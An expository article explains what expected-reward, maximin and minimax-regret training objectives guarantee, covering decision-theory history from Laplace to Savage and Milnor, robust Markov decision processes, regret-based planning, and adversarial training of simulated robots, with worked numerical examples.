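# What worst-case and regret-based training objectives guarantee about model behaviour

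## What expected-reward, worst-case and regret objectives promise

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program so that it tends to score higher. Scores depend on the situation as well as on the program, so the developer has to decide how to weigh results from many situations. Most developers maximise the average, or expected, reward. Some instead use maximin, which makes the result in the worst situation as good as possible. Others use minimax regret, which measures how far the program falls short of what was achievable in each situation and keeps the largest shortfall as small as possible.

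The choice of objective matters mainly when a program must do worse in one situation to do better in another, and it matters most for situations that are rare or chosen by an opponent. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs barely changes the average reward. Maximin and minimax regret do take it into account, and each gives a mathematical guarantee about every situation on a list that the developer draws up in advance. The guarantees hold for an exact optimum and for the reward as written. They do not cover situations missing from the list, and they cannot reveal that a program has learned a proxy goal if that goal earns full reward in every listed situation.

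### Definitions

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the program (the agent) chooses what to do. It is usually a neural network. A level, $\theta$, is one fully specified situation that the policy may face, such as one maze layout with its walls and goal in place. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, define the return of a policy on a level as

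$$U_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness within the level and in the policy's choices.

The levels that the developer wants to guard against form the uncertainty set, $\Theta$. In other problems the set may hold different physical dynamics or different reward functions, and the formulas stay the same. If level $\theta$ turns up with probability $p(\theta)$, the expected-reward objective is

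$$\max_\pi \sum_{\theta\in\Theta} p(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi).$$

Maximin drops the probabilities and looks only at the lowest return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\Theta} U_\theta(\pi).$$

Statisticians who count losses instead of gains call the same rule minimax. Regret compares the policy with the best that any policy could have done on that level, and minimax regret makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

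$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi),\qquad \min_\pi\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

### Three policies, three winners

Suppose there are only three levels: a common one that makes up 98% of cases, a rare one that makes up 1%, and one that makes up the remaining 1%, where nearly every attempt fails. A developer must choose one of policies A, B and C outright.

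| Policy | Common (98%) | Rare (1%) | Nearly hopeless (1%) | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.890 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The best achievable returns on the three levels are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Subtracting each policy's returns from these gives its regrets, which are 0, 0.8 and 0.1 for A; 0.1, 0 and 0.1 for B; and 0.7, 0.5 and 0 for C. Expected reward therefore picks A, maximin picks C and minimax regret picks B.

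Maximising expected reward gives only a weak guarantee about rare levels. It is the same as minimising average regret, because the best achievable return on a level does not depend on the chosen policy. Regret is never negative, so a policy with average regret $\varepsilon$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon/p$ on a level of probability $p$. Policy A has average regret 0.009, so its regret on a 1% level could be as high as 0.9, and its actual regret on the rare level is 0.8. The bound loosens as $p$ shrinks, and it is useless for a level that comes up once in a million runs.

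A maximin policy's return is at least the maximin value on every level in the set. In the table that value is 0.1. This guarantee is nearly useless, because the nearly hopeless level determines the value and C gives up most of the return on the common level to reach it. If some level returned zero whatever the agent did, as an unsolvable maze does, the maximin value would be zero and every policy with non-negative returns would satisfy maximin equally well.

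Minimax regret also gives a floor, but the floor varies by level. If $r^*$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, then on every level the return is at least the best achievable return minus $r^*$. For B, this guarantees at least 0.9 on the common level and 0.7 on the rare one. It guarantees nothing on the nearly hopeless level, where even the best achievable return is low. The two rules coincide when the best achievable return is the same on every level, because regret is then a constant minus the return.

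Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove a sharper result in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose every success earns at least $S_{\min}$, every failure earns at most $F_{\max}$, and the gap between the two is wider than the range of rewards within either group. If some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that does so. This is because such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails on a winnable level has regret at least as large as the gap. Neither maximin nor uniform random sampling of levels guarantees this in general. The result depends heavily on the assumption that one policy can win every winnable level.

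Which guarantee a developer should want depends on how bad failure would be. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) recommend worst-case return when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, and give surgical casualties as an example. They recommend worst-case regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible.

### Laplace, Wald and Savage

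All three objectives are older than reinforcement learning. They began as rules for making decisions when the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774 to treat such states as equally probable. In the modern form of the Laplace rule, which Gustafsson (2022) gives in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, one assigns equal probability to each state for which one has no probability, then maximises expected utility. Drawing training levels uniformly at random, the simplest form of domain randomisation, applies this rule. A developer who knows the real frequencies, as in the table above, does not need it.

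In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics as decision-making, in work that includes *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949). His rule was to minimise the greatest possible loss, where loss meant negative income. Leonard Savage reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) that Wald offered no argument for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some. Savage's own version replaced negative income with the gap between what one gets and what one could have got with full knowledge of the state. He called this gap "loss" because he found the name "regret" too charged with emotion. He also gave Wald much of the credit, because the two versions agree on the problems that Wald regarded as typical.

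Savage argues against the negative-income version with the example of a ladder whose owner suspects it is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit whether or not the old one is sound. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner should buy a new ladder, which may be reasonable. But suppose the owner can test the old one free of charge, and the test is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected result of −1.09, slightly worse than the −1 from buying a new one regardless. Under maximin, the owner should therefore still throw the old ladder away, whatever the test shows. Minimising maximum regret instead favours following the test, which has a regret of at most 0.09, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. The difference is serious for an agent that can gather information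 before it commits itself, because a worst-case objective can make that information worthless to it.

Savage did not think his own rule was right in general either. An American following it literally in 1954 would have had to use a fair coin to decide on an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He defended it as a practical rule for cases when the maximum loss it guarantees is small. Someone who follows it can then reply to a critic who has better inside information that they can lose only a little, whereas the critic's alternative may lose a great deal.

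Savage also gave an example of how protecting against the worst case can reduce accuracy elsewhere. In estimating an unknown proportion from a large sample, the estimate that minimises worst-case squared error is 0.64% better than the ordinary sample proportion when the true value is one half. The ordinary estimate is better when the true value is at least 0.04 away from one half, and its advantage is 3.5% at a true value of 0.6. In his 1971 preface to the later edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

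### Adding a policy that nobody picks

Adding a policy D to the table, with returns of 0, 0 and 1.0, raises the best achievable return on the third level from 0.1 to 1.0. Every other policy's regret on that level therefore rises by 0.9, even though D fails on the other two levels.

| Policy | Regret, common | Regret, rare | Regret, nearly hopeless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
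| B | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

Minimax regret now selects C. Its ranking of B and C has reversed, even though the returns of A, B and C have not changed and none of the three objectives selects D. Expected reward still selects A, and maximin still selects C.

Decision theorists call this menu dependence. Savage credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who switches to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. He concedes that the rule would be absurd as an account of which option is best, but replies that nobody claims it is one. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals less as a defect than as evidence that a decision-maker perceives the odds as ambiguous.

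For training, the practical point lies in what counts as the menu. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, write regret relative to an explicit menu $M$ of options,

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi;M)=\max_{\pi'\in M}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi),$$

and allow $M$ to differ from the set of options that the decision-maker can still choose. In the example D could belong to $M$ without being available at all, and the choice would still move from B to C. A developer who measures regret against the best conceivable policy for each level, or against a second trained agent, is choosing $M$. One wrong entry in that benchmark, on one level, can change which policy wins everywhere.

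The menu also affects decisions made over time. Halpern and Leung describe a procrastinator who plans to start studying tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, postpones again. In a case they construct, a person who minimises regret does this if the menu holds only the plans still open to her, but not if it also includes the opportunities she has passed up. More generally, they prove that keeping forgone opportunities in the menu prevents such reversals as long as she learns nothing new about the world. If she does learn something, keeping them is necessary but not sufficient. An expected-reward maximiser who updates her probabilities in the ordinary way never reverses her plans like this. A trained policy is a complete plan fixed at the start, so the problem arises mainly when someone re-optimises it partway through.

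### Milnor's axioms and what each rule breaks

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), an axiomatic study for the RAND Corporation, compares these rules by which reasonable-looking requirements each one satisfies. The returns form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each level.

Laplace's rule violates column duplication, the requirement that splitting one level into two identical copies should change nothing. With equal weight on the three columns of the original table, B has the highest average, 0.57 against 0.33 for A. But if the level generator produces 98 layouts that all behave like the common level, equal weight on the resulting 100 levels restores the 98%, 1% and 1% of the first example, and A has the highest average. The task is the same in both cases and is only described in finer detail in the second. Domain randomisation has the same weakness, because its weighting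 of levels depends on which parameters the designer happened to randomise.

Maximin satisfies column duplication but breaks column linearity, the principle that adding the same bonus to every entry in a column should not matter because the agent's choice cannot affect the bonus. The lecture slides in TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) use the name "bonus invariance". Adding 1 to every return on the nearly hopeless level changes the worst returns of A, B and C to 0, 0.8 and 0.3, so maximin switches from C to B. Regret does not change, because the bonus raises the best achievable return by the same amount.

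Minimax regret violates row adjunction, the requirement that adding a policy should not change the ranking of the existing policies. Adding policy D, for example, changed that ranking. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2007) shows that minimax regret still satisfies a weaker version of the axiom, under which a new policy must leave the ranking unchanged if, on every level, some existing policy does at least as well. D could change the ranking because it was uniquely best on the nearly hopeless level.

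Maximin and minimax regret both satisfy Milnor's dominance condition, which requires only that a policy rank above another if it is better on every level. But both fail a stronger condition, which requires a policy to rank above another if it is at least as good on every level and strictly better on some. Maximin ranks two such policies equally whenever their worst returns match. For example, if C returned 0.9 on the common level instead of 0.3, its maximin score would not change, because its worst return would still be 0.1.

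Gustafsson proves that no rule can avoid this kind of problem entirely. The proof starts with two options whose returns are (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two indistinguishable levels. By symmetry, they rank equally. If the second level is duplicated, the options become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and they should still rank equally. A third option, (2, 2, 1), is then added. It differs from (1, 2, 2) only by a swap of two levels, so those two also rank equally. By transitivity, (2, 2, 1) ranks equally with (2, 1, 1), even though it is better on one level and worse on none. No rule can therefore satisfy symmetry, transitivity, column duplication, indifference to added options and strong dominance together. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to how the states are divided is no special objection to Laplace's rule.

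Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible returns on different levels overlap. If every possible return on nearly hopeless levels lies below every possible return on the other levels, the same axioms also permit a rule that ignores the nearly hopeless levels and applies maximin to the rest. A similar result holds for minimax regret. In the running example, an agent could presumably score 0 on the common level by standing still, so the ranges overlap and this exception does not apply.

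### Randomised policies and the minimax theorem

So far, the agent has had to choose a single policy. Letting it randomise between policies can lower its worst-case expected regret. Savage's simplest illustration is an even-money bet of one unit. Taking the bet has regret 1 if it loses, and declining it has regret 1 if it would have won. Flipping a fair coin to decide has an expected regret of one half in either case, which is the lowest worst-case expected regret possible.

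Randomising makes the problem equivalent to a two-player game in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann had worked out the theory of such games in 1928. One player chooses a policy. The other, whom decision theorists call nature, chooses a probability distribution $\beta$ over levels so as to hurt the agent. If nature sees the policy first, it can simply name the worst level. The interesting case is the one in which neither player sees the other's choice. For finitely many levels, states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed time limit, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove

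$$\max_\pi\min_\beta U(\pi,\beta)=\min_\beta\max_\pi U(\pi,\beta),$$

where $U(\pi,\beta)$ is the average return when nature draws levels from $\beta$. The same equality holds for average regret, with the roles of max and min exchanged. The proof rewrites a randomised policy as a lottery over deterministic ones. Average return is then linear in the agent's lottery and linear in nature's distribution, which is the condition that von Neumann's theorem needs.

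The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating. A worst-case policy is therefore also a best response to some worst-case distribution of levels. In the original table, nature's worst distribution for maximin puts all its weight on the nearly hopeless level, so Policy C is the policy an expected-reward maximiser would choose if every level were nearly hopeless.

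The regret version is more balanced, though perhaps less than one would hope. If the agent can mix policies, it minimises its largest regret by playing B about 87% of the time, A 11% and C 2%, which lowers that regret from 0.1 to about 0.098. Nature's matching worst-case distribution puts roughly 13% of its weight on the common level, 2% on the rare one and 85% on the nearly hopeless one. Under that distribution A, B and C all earn the same average return of about 0.129, so policy A is a best response even though its largest regret is 0.8. Training a policy to optimality on the worst-case distribution is therefore not enough to guarantee the lowest possible maximum regret. The policy must also be one whose expected regret nature cannot raise by choosing a different distribution.

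Mixing also changes the effect of adding D. With D available, the best lottery plays D about 48% of the time, B 35%, A 16% and C never, and its largest regret is 0.52. The strange switch to C no longer happens. The relative odds of A and B still depend on the menu, with A going from about one eighth as likely as B to about half as likely when D is added.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to choose a prior, the distribution over environments that a learning agent starts from. Developers without domain knowledge commonly use a uniform prior. The minimax-Bayes approach uses the worst-case prior and its corresponding policy. Villin and colleagues state the guarantee for returns, which is that the policy's average return under any other distribution over the same levels is at least as high as under the worst-case prior. In simulations, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that such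 policies, even when computed only approximately, were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior. They focus on regret because an unrestricted worst-case prior could otherwise include only environments in which all rewards are zero.

That regret must be measured against an oracle that knows the actual level. If the oracle knows only nature's distribution, the equality fails whenever two environments have no optimal policy in common, because an agent that is told the distribution can match the oracle and have no regret, while an agent that is not told generally cannot.

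Villin and colleagues applied the method to teamwork with unfamiliar partners, treating each possible team as a separate environment. Their policies were more robust than those from self-play, fictitious play, or training on a uniform mix of partners, including in a cooking task where each player sees only part of the kitchen.

### Chance inside a level

All these formulas take the worst case over levels, after the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ has averaged over chance within each level. They therefore weight a rare disaster within a level by its small probability.

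Suppose a level has two routes, a bridge and a detour. Crossing the bridge earns 1, except that one time in a thousand it collapses and the return is −100. The detour always earns 0.8. The average return from crossing is 0.899, so crossing is optimal on this level and has zero regret. If this is the only level, crossing is also optimal under maximin. A policy that minimises worst-case regret will therefore be caught in the collapse once in every thousand runs on average, without violating the objective's guarantee.

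Suppose the developer had instead defined two levels, one in which the bridge holds and one in which it collapses. Crossing would then have a regret of 100.8 on the collapsing level, against at most 0.2 for the detour, and both maximin and minimax regret would choose the detour. Whether the guarantee covers the collapse therefore depends on whether the developer specifies it as part of a level or leaves it to chance. If it is specified, however, regret compares the agent with an oracle that has advance information about whether the bridge will hold, and an agent without that information cannot match it.

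### Regret over time

Online learning, the study of agents that keep deciding and adjusting over many rounds, uses the word "regret" for a different quantity. Dennis and colleagues trace a line from Savage's rule through early work on sequential decisions to the modern literature on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The statistician James Hannan studied a closely related measure for repeated games. As *A Conversation with James Hannan* explains, it is the excess of average risk over a benchmark computed from the opponent's actual past plays. In terms of returns, a standard form of cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is

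$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_{\theta_i}(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_{\theta_i}(\pi_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the situation in round $i$ and $\pi_i$ is what the agent did there. The benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight, whereas minimax regret compares the agent with the best policy for each level separately.

In a typical theorem in this field, cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem bounds only the total, so individual rounds can still have large regret. For example, a cumulative regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but it could come from 100 rounds that each fall short of the benchmark by a full unit and 9,900 that match it. A minimax-regret bound of 0.1 would rule out an expected shortfall that large on any level, however rare the level, but the bound does not shrink with experience.

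## Robust control: planning against the worst dynamics in a set

So far the uncertainty set has mostly held whole levels, such as maze layouts. In robust control it holds possible dynamics, meaning the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Engineers estimate these probabilities from data or build them into a simulator, and a plan that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities can do badly under the true ones. Robust control therefore plans against the worst dynamics in the set.

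### One uncertain probability

Suppose an agent acts only once. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The developer's best estimate of $p$ is 0.9, but the evidence only shows that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.95.

| Choice | Return at $p=0.9$ | Worst return in the set | Largest regret in the set | Return at $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
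| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Risky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Risky 82% of the time | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Maximising expected reward at the best estimate selects the risky action. Maximin selects the safe one, because its reward of 0.5 is more than the risky action's worst case of 0.4. Minimax regret selects the risky one, because its regret is at most 0.1, when $p$ is 0.4, whereas the safe action's regret reaches 0.45 when $p$ is 0.95. If the agent may randomise and plays risky with probability $q$, its regret is $0.1q$ at the low end of the range and $0.45(1-q)$ at the high end. The two are equal at $q=0.45/0.55$, or about 82%.

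Now suppose that the true value of $p$ is 0.3, which is outside the set. The risky action earns 0.3, and its regret of 0.2 is twice the minimax regret bound. The safe action still earns 0.5, but only because its payoff doesn't depend on $p$. If the developer had put $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95, maximin would also have chosen the risky action, with a supposed minimum of 0.6, and earned 0.3. None of the three rules gives a guarantee for probabilities that the developer left out of the set.

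### The robust Bellman recursion

Most tasks take many steps. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A planner that knows these probabilities can find the best policy by dynamic programming. It works backwards from the end of the task and gives each state a value, which is the highest sum of immediate reward and expected next-state value that any action can achieve.

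Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended this method to uncertain probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the developer supplies a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over the next state. The robust Bellman recursion is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

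Robust dynamic programming differs from ordinary dynamic programming only in taking a minimum over the set of distributions. For each action, the planner assumes the distribution that gives the lowest expected future value.

Replacing the maximum over actions with the action that a given policy takes produces a value $V^\pi(s)$ for that policy. If the true dynamics lie in the set, the policy's expected return from $s$ is at least $V^\pi(s)$. The proof works backwards from later states to earlier ones. Suppose the bound holds at every state the agent might reach next. The true distribution over those states is one of the candidates, so the expected value under it is at least the minimum over all the candidates, and the bound holds at the current state too.

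The certificate holds even if the policy is not optimal. A badly trained policy will have a low floor, but that floor is still valid if computed correctly. The computation can also be approximate. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the inner minimisation by a simple search that stops at a chosen accuracy. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the search always errs slightly low, so the floor remains valid. The search adds only a logarithmic factor to the computing time of ordinary dynamic programming.

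### Rectangularity

The recursion takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which is valid only if the set allows the dynamics for each state and action to be chosen independently. Such a set is called rectangular. Iyengar proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over to the robust problem when the set is rectangular.

In practice, uncertain transition probabilities often share a cause. Suppose a drone must fly two legs to deliver a parcel and earns 1 if it arrives. In a west wind it completes the first leg with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. In an east wind these probabilities are swapped, so the drone arrives with probability 0.45 in either wind. A rectangular set also allows an east wind on the first leg and a west wind on the second, so the recursion values the second leg at 0.5 and the whole flight at 0.25. If delivery by road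 earns 0.4 for certain, the robust plan uses the road, even though flying is better in both winds that can occur.

The certificate is still correct, because the enlarged set contains both real possibilities, but it is lower than it needs to be. The same thing happens in medicine when an underlying condition affects how a patient responds at every stage of an illness, because a rectangular adversary can give the patient a different condition at each stage.

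Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. For general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any efficient method to work in all cases. The best policy may also need to randomise and to remember its history, because earlier transitions are evidence about which dynamics apply. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that, without any assumption about the rewards, the only tractable sets are those where transition probabilities can vary independently for each state or for each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* studies a compromise in which every transition probability is a linear function of one shared, uncertain matrix of factors. Grand-Clément and colleagues' result implies that any tractable compromise of this kind must restrict the rewards.

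Robust control problems also differ in whether nature can change its choice over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that fixed dynamics are easier to estimate from data but seem to make planning hard, so they let nature choose afresh at every step. In discounted tasks, this makes little difference to the worst-case value. The gap between the worst-case values under fixed and changing dynamics shrinks geometrically as the task gets longer, and it vanishes for tasks that never end. The drone's extra caution comes instead from letting nature choose separately for different states.

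### Where the set comes from, and how much data it needs

Nilim and El Ghaoui build their sets from observed transitions, keeping every distribution under which the observed counts are not too unlikely. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, construct a region that contains the true parameters with probability $1-\beta$, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With at least the same probability, the policy's true performance is no lower than this worst-case value. With $\beta$ at 5%, up to one dataset in twenty would produce a region that excludes the true parameters, and a policy planned on such a region has no guaranteed minimum performance.

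Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the uncertainty sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, and that planning over non-rectangular sets is provably intractable. A developer can enlarge such a set until it is rectangular, but this makes the resulting policy more cautious.

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether a robust policy needs more data than an ordinary one depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. The paper assumes a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action, and counts the samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary reinforcement learning with $S$ states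 and $A$ actions needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. Suppose up to a share $\sigma$ of the probability can shift between next states at each step, which is a limit on total variation distance. For small $\sigma$, the robust problem needs about as many samples as the ordinary one. Once $\sigma$ exceeds roughly $1-\gamma$, it needs only $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\sigma\varepsilon^2)$, about a fiftieth as many when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\sigma$ is 0.5.

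Learning takes fewer samples here because nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state does not last long and there is less about the distant future to estimate. The target is also lower, since the best worst-case value falls as $\sigma$ grows. For sets measured by chi-squared distance, which penalises large relative changes in probability, the number of samples instead grows in proportion to the size of the set when the set is large.

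### Planning for regret

Worst-case value suits dynamic programming because the worst future from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Regret lacks this property because it compares the policy with the best alternative under the same dynamics. Regret is large when those dynamics are bad for the policy and good for some alternative, and the dynamics at a late state affect what the agent could have earned by acting differently at the start.

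Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, begin with a recursion for the regret of a policy when the dynamics $\theta$ are known:

$$\text{reg}_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\text{gap}_\theta(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{reg}_\theta(s')\Big].$$

Here $T_\theta$ gives the transition probabilities. The gap is the value an agent loses by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Total regret is the expected sum of these gaps along a trajectory. To plan under uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues consider the worst sample of the dynamics at each step and have the agent pick the action that limits regret under it.

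This method can overstate regret even when the uncertainties at different states and actions are independent, the condition under which they state that it is exact. Suppose a driver can take road b, which costs 0 or 1.2, or road a, which is free and leads to a junction where she must choose between roads x and y, each costing 0 or 1. All the costs are independent. Taking a and then x has a regret of at most 1, and taking b has a regret of up to 1.2, so the route through x is the better choice. The recursion assigns that route a regret of 2. At the junction it counts a regret of 1 for the case where x costs 1 and y is free. At the start it adds another 1 for the case where x and y both cost 1 and b is free. These cases can't both occur, because y is free in one and costs 1 in the other, but the planner adds their regrets and chooses b.

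The computed regret is still an upper bound, because the worst case is taken over a set that includes every consistent case. As with the robust value recursion, the guarantee holds, but the chosen policy may not be the best one.

For uncertainties that depend on each other, Rigter and colleagues offer an adjustable approximation in which nature must keep the same sample for $n$ steps before it can switch. Doubling $n$ never makes the optimal bound worse, and as $n$ grows without limit, the approximate problem becomes the original one. In the driver's case, the whole trip takes two steps, so $n = 2$ is enough to remove the contradiction. However, computing time in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states that the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

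One of their test problems shows why the dependence matters. An underwater glider must cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown hour between 6am and 6pm, and each of 12 samples holds the ocean current forecast for one hour. If nature can switch samples at every step, the glider may encounter the morning's currents in one place and the afternoon's in the next. In this problem and in a simulated disaster rescue, holding the sample fixed for longer substantially reduced the largest regret. With large enough $n$, the method beat an exact solver restricted to deterministic policies without memory. An older shortcut, which compares each action only with the best immediate alternative, performed poorly.

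These regret bounds cover only the samples used in planning, 12 for each glider problem and 15 for each of the others. Rigter and colleagues also measured regret on 100 new samples per problem. Their method still did well in disaster rescue, but on the glider problems its results overlapped more with those of the other methods.

### A learned adversary for simulated robots

All these methods update a value for every state, which is impossible for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact minimum with a second neural network. The first network, the protagonist, controls a simulated robot. The second, the adversary, applies forces to chosen parts of the robot's body, such as its feet if it walks, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. These forces were meant to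 represent errors in the simulator. Unexpected friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion.

The protagonist trains for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. The developer sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. If the maximum is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the adversary can make the task impossible.

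Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task against an adversary, each from a different random starting point, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. On four locomotion tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher mean reward even when tested without an adversary. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but scored slightly lower on Swimmer and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or the ground friction, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward.

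These results encouraged much later work, but they do not certify a lower bound on the worst-case return. The robust Bellman recursion computes a value at or below the true return for all dynamics in the set. A policy's score against a learned adversary is instead an upper bound on the worst-case return, because that adversary is only one of those allowed. A high score may mean that the policy is robust or that the adversary is weak.

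### Why alternating training can fail to converge

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied alternating training in one of the simplest settings of control theory, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Their main example has a single number $x$ as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t.$$

The controller chooses $u$ and the adversary chooses $w$. The controller's loss at each step is $x^2+u^2-2.0736w^2$, which the adversary tries to raise. The last term penalizes the adversary for large $w$. The players use the rules $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each step multiplies the state $x$ by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The state shrinks to zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and does not settle otherwise. The game has an equilibrium at $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$.

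Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ with no adversary. The factor is 0.63, so the controller is stable. With $K$ fixed, however, the adversary's problem has no solution. Gradient steps keep raising $L$, and once $L$ passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit.

Training can also fail from a more robust starting controller. At $K=-6.6$ the adversary has a best response, $L\approx-2.56$, and the system remains stable. Training then holds the adversary fixed while improving the controller, and this step destabilises the system. The adversary keeps pushing in proportion to $x$, and its effort reduces the controller's cost, so the controller can lower its cost without limit by weakening its control until $x$ barely shrinks. The failure occurs with exact gradients and extremely small steps, so better data or slower learning would not prevent it.

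Zhang and colleagues also give a version that provably converges. It updates the controller by one small step, recomputes the adversary's full best response, and repeats. The proof requires a starting controller that already keeps the system stable against the worst-case disturbance, and they describe how to find one with methods from classical robust control. The guarantee applies to linear systems, although the final controller also tolerates nonlinear disturbances. No comparable theorem was available for neural networks. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that an overly strong adversary can make training unstable and even reduce robustness when the system is hard to stabilise.

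### Overfitting to one adversary

Training can also converge and still produce a fragile policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to walk east while an adversary chooses wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. Randomising the wind independently at each step does not help much, because the pushes cancel out on average. The robot needs to face a steady wind whose direction it cannot predict, so the adversary must randomise between whole strategies. A single standard policy network cannot represent such a mixture.

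They tested this by training several robots, each with its own adversary, and then swapping the adversaries. These adversaries altered a robot's actions instead of pushing on its joints. Each robot did well against its own adversary but very badly against those from other runs, even though every adversary stayed within the permitted limits. Training each robot against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, largely removed the problem.

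The next table gives average rewards on held-out versions of three tasks with altered friction. The researchers chose the ranges of mass and friction that domain randomisation covered.

| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
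| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

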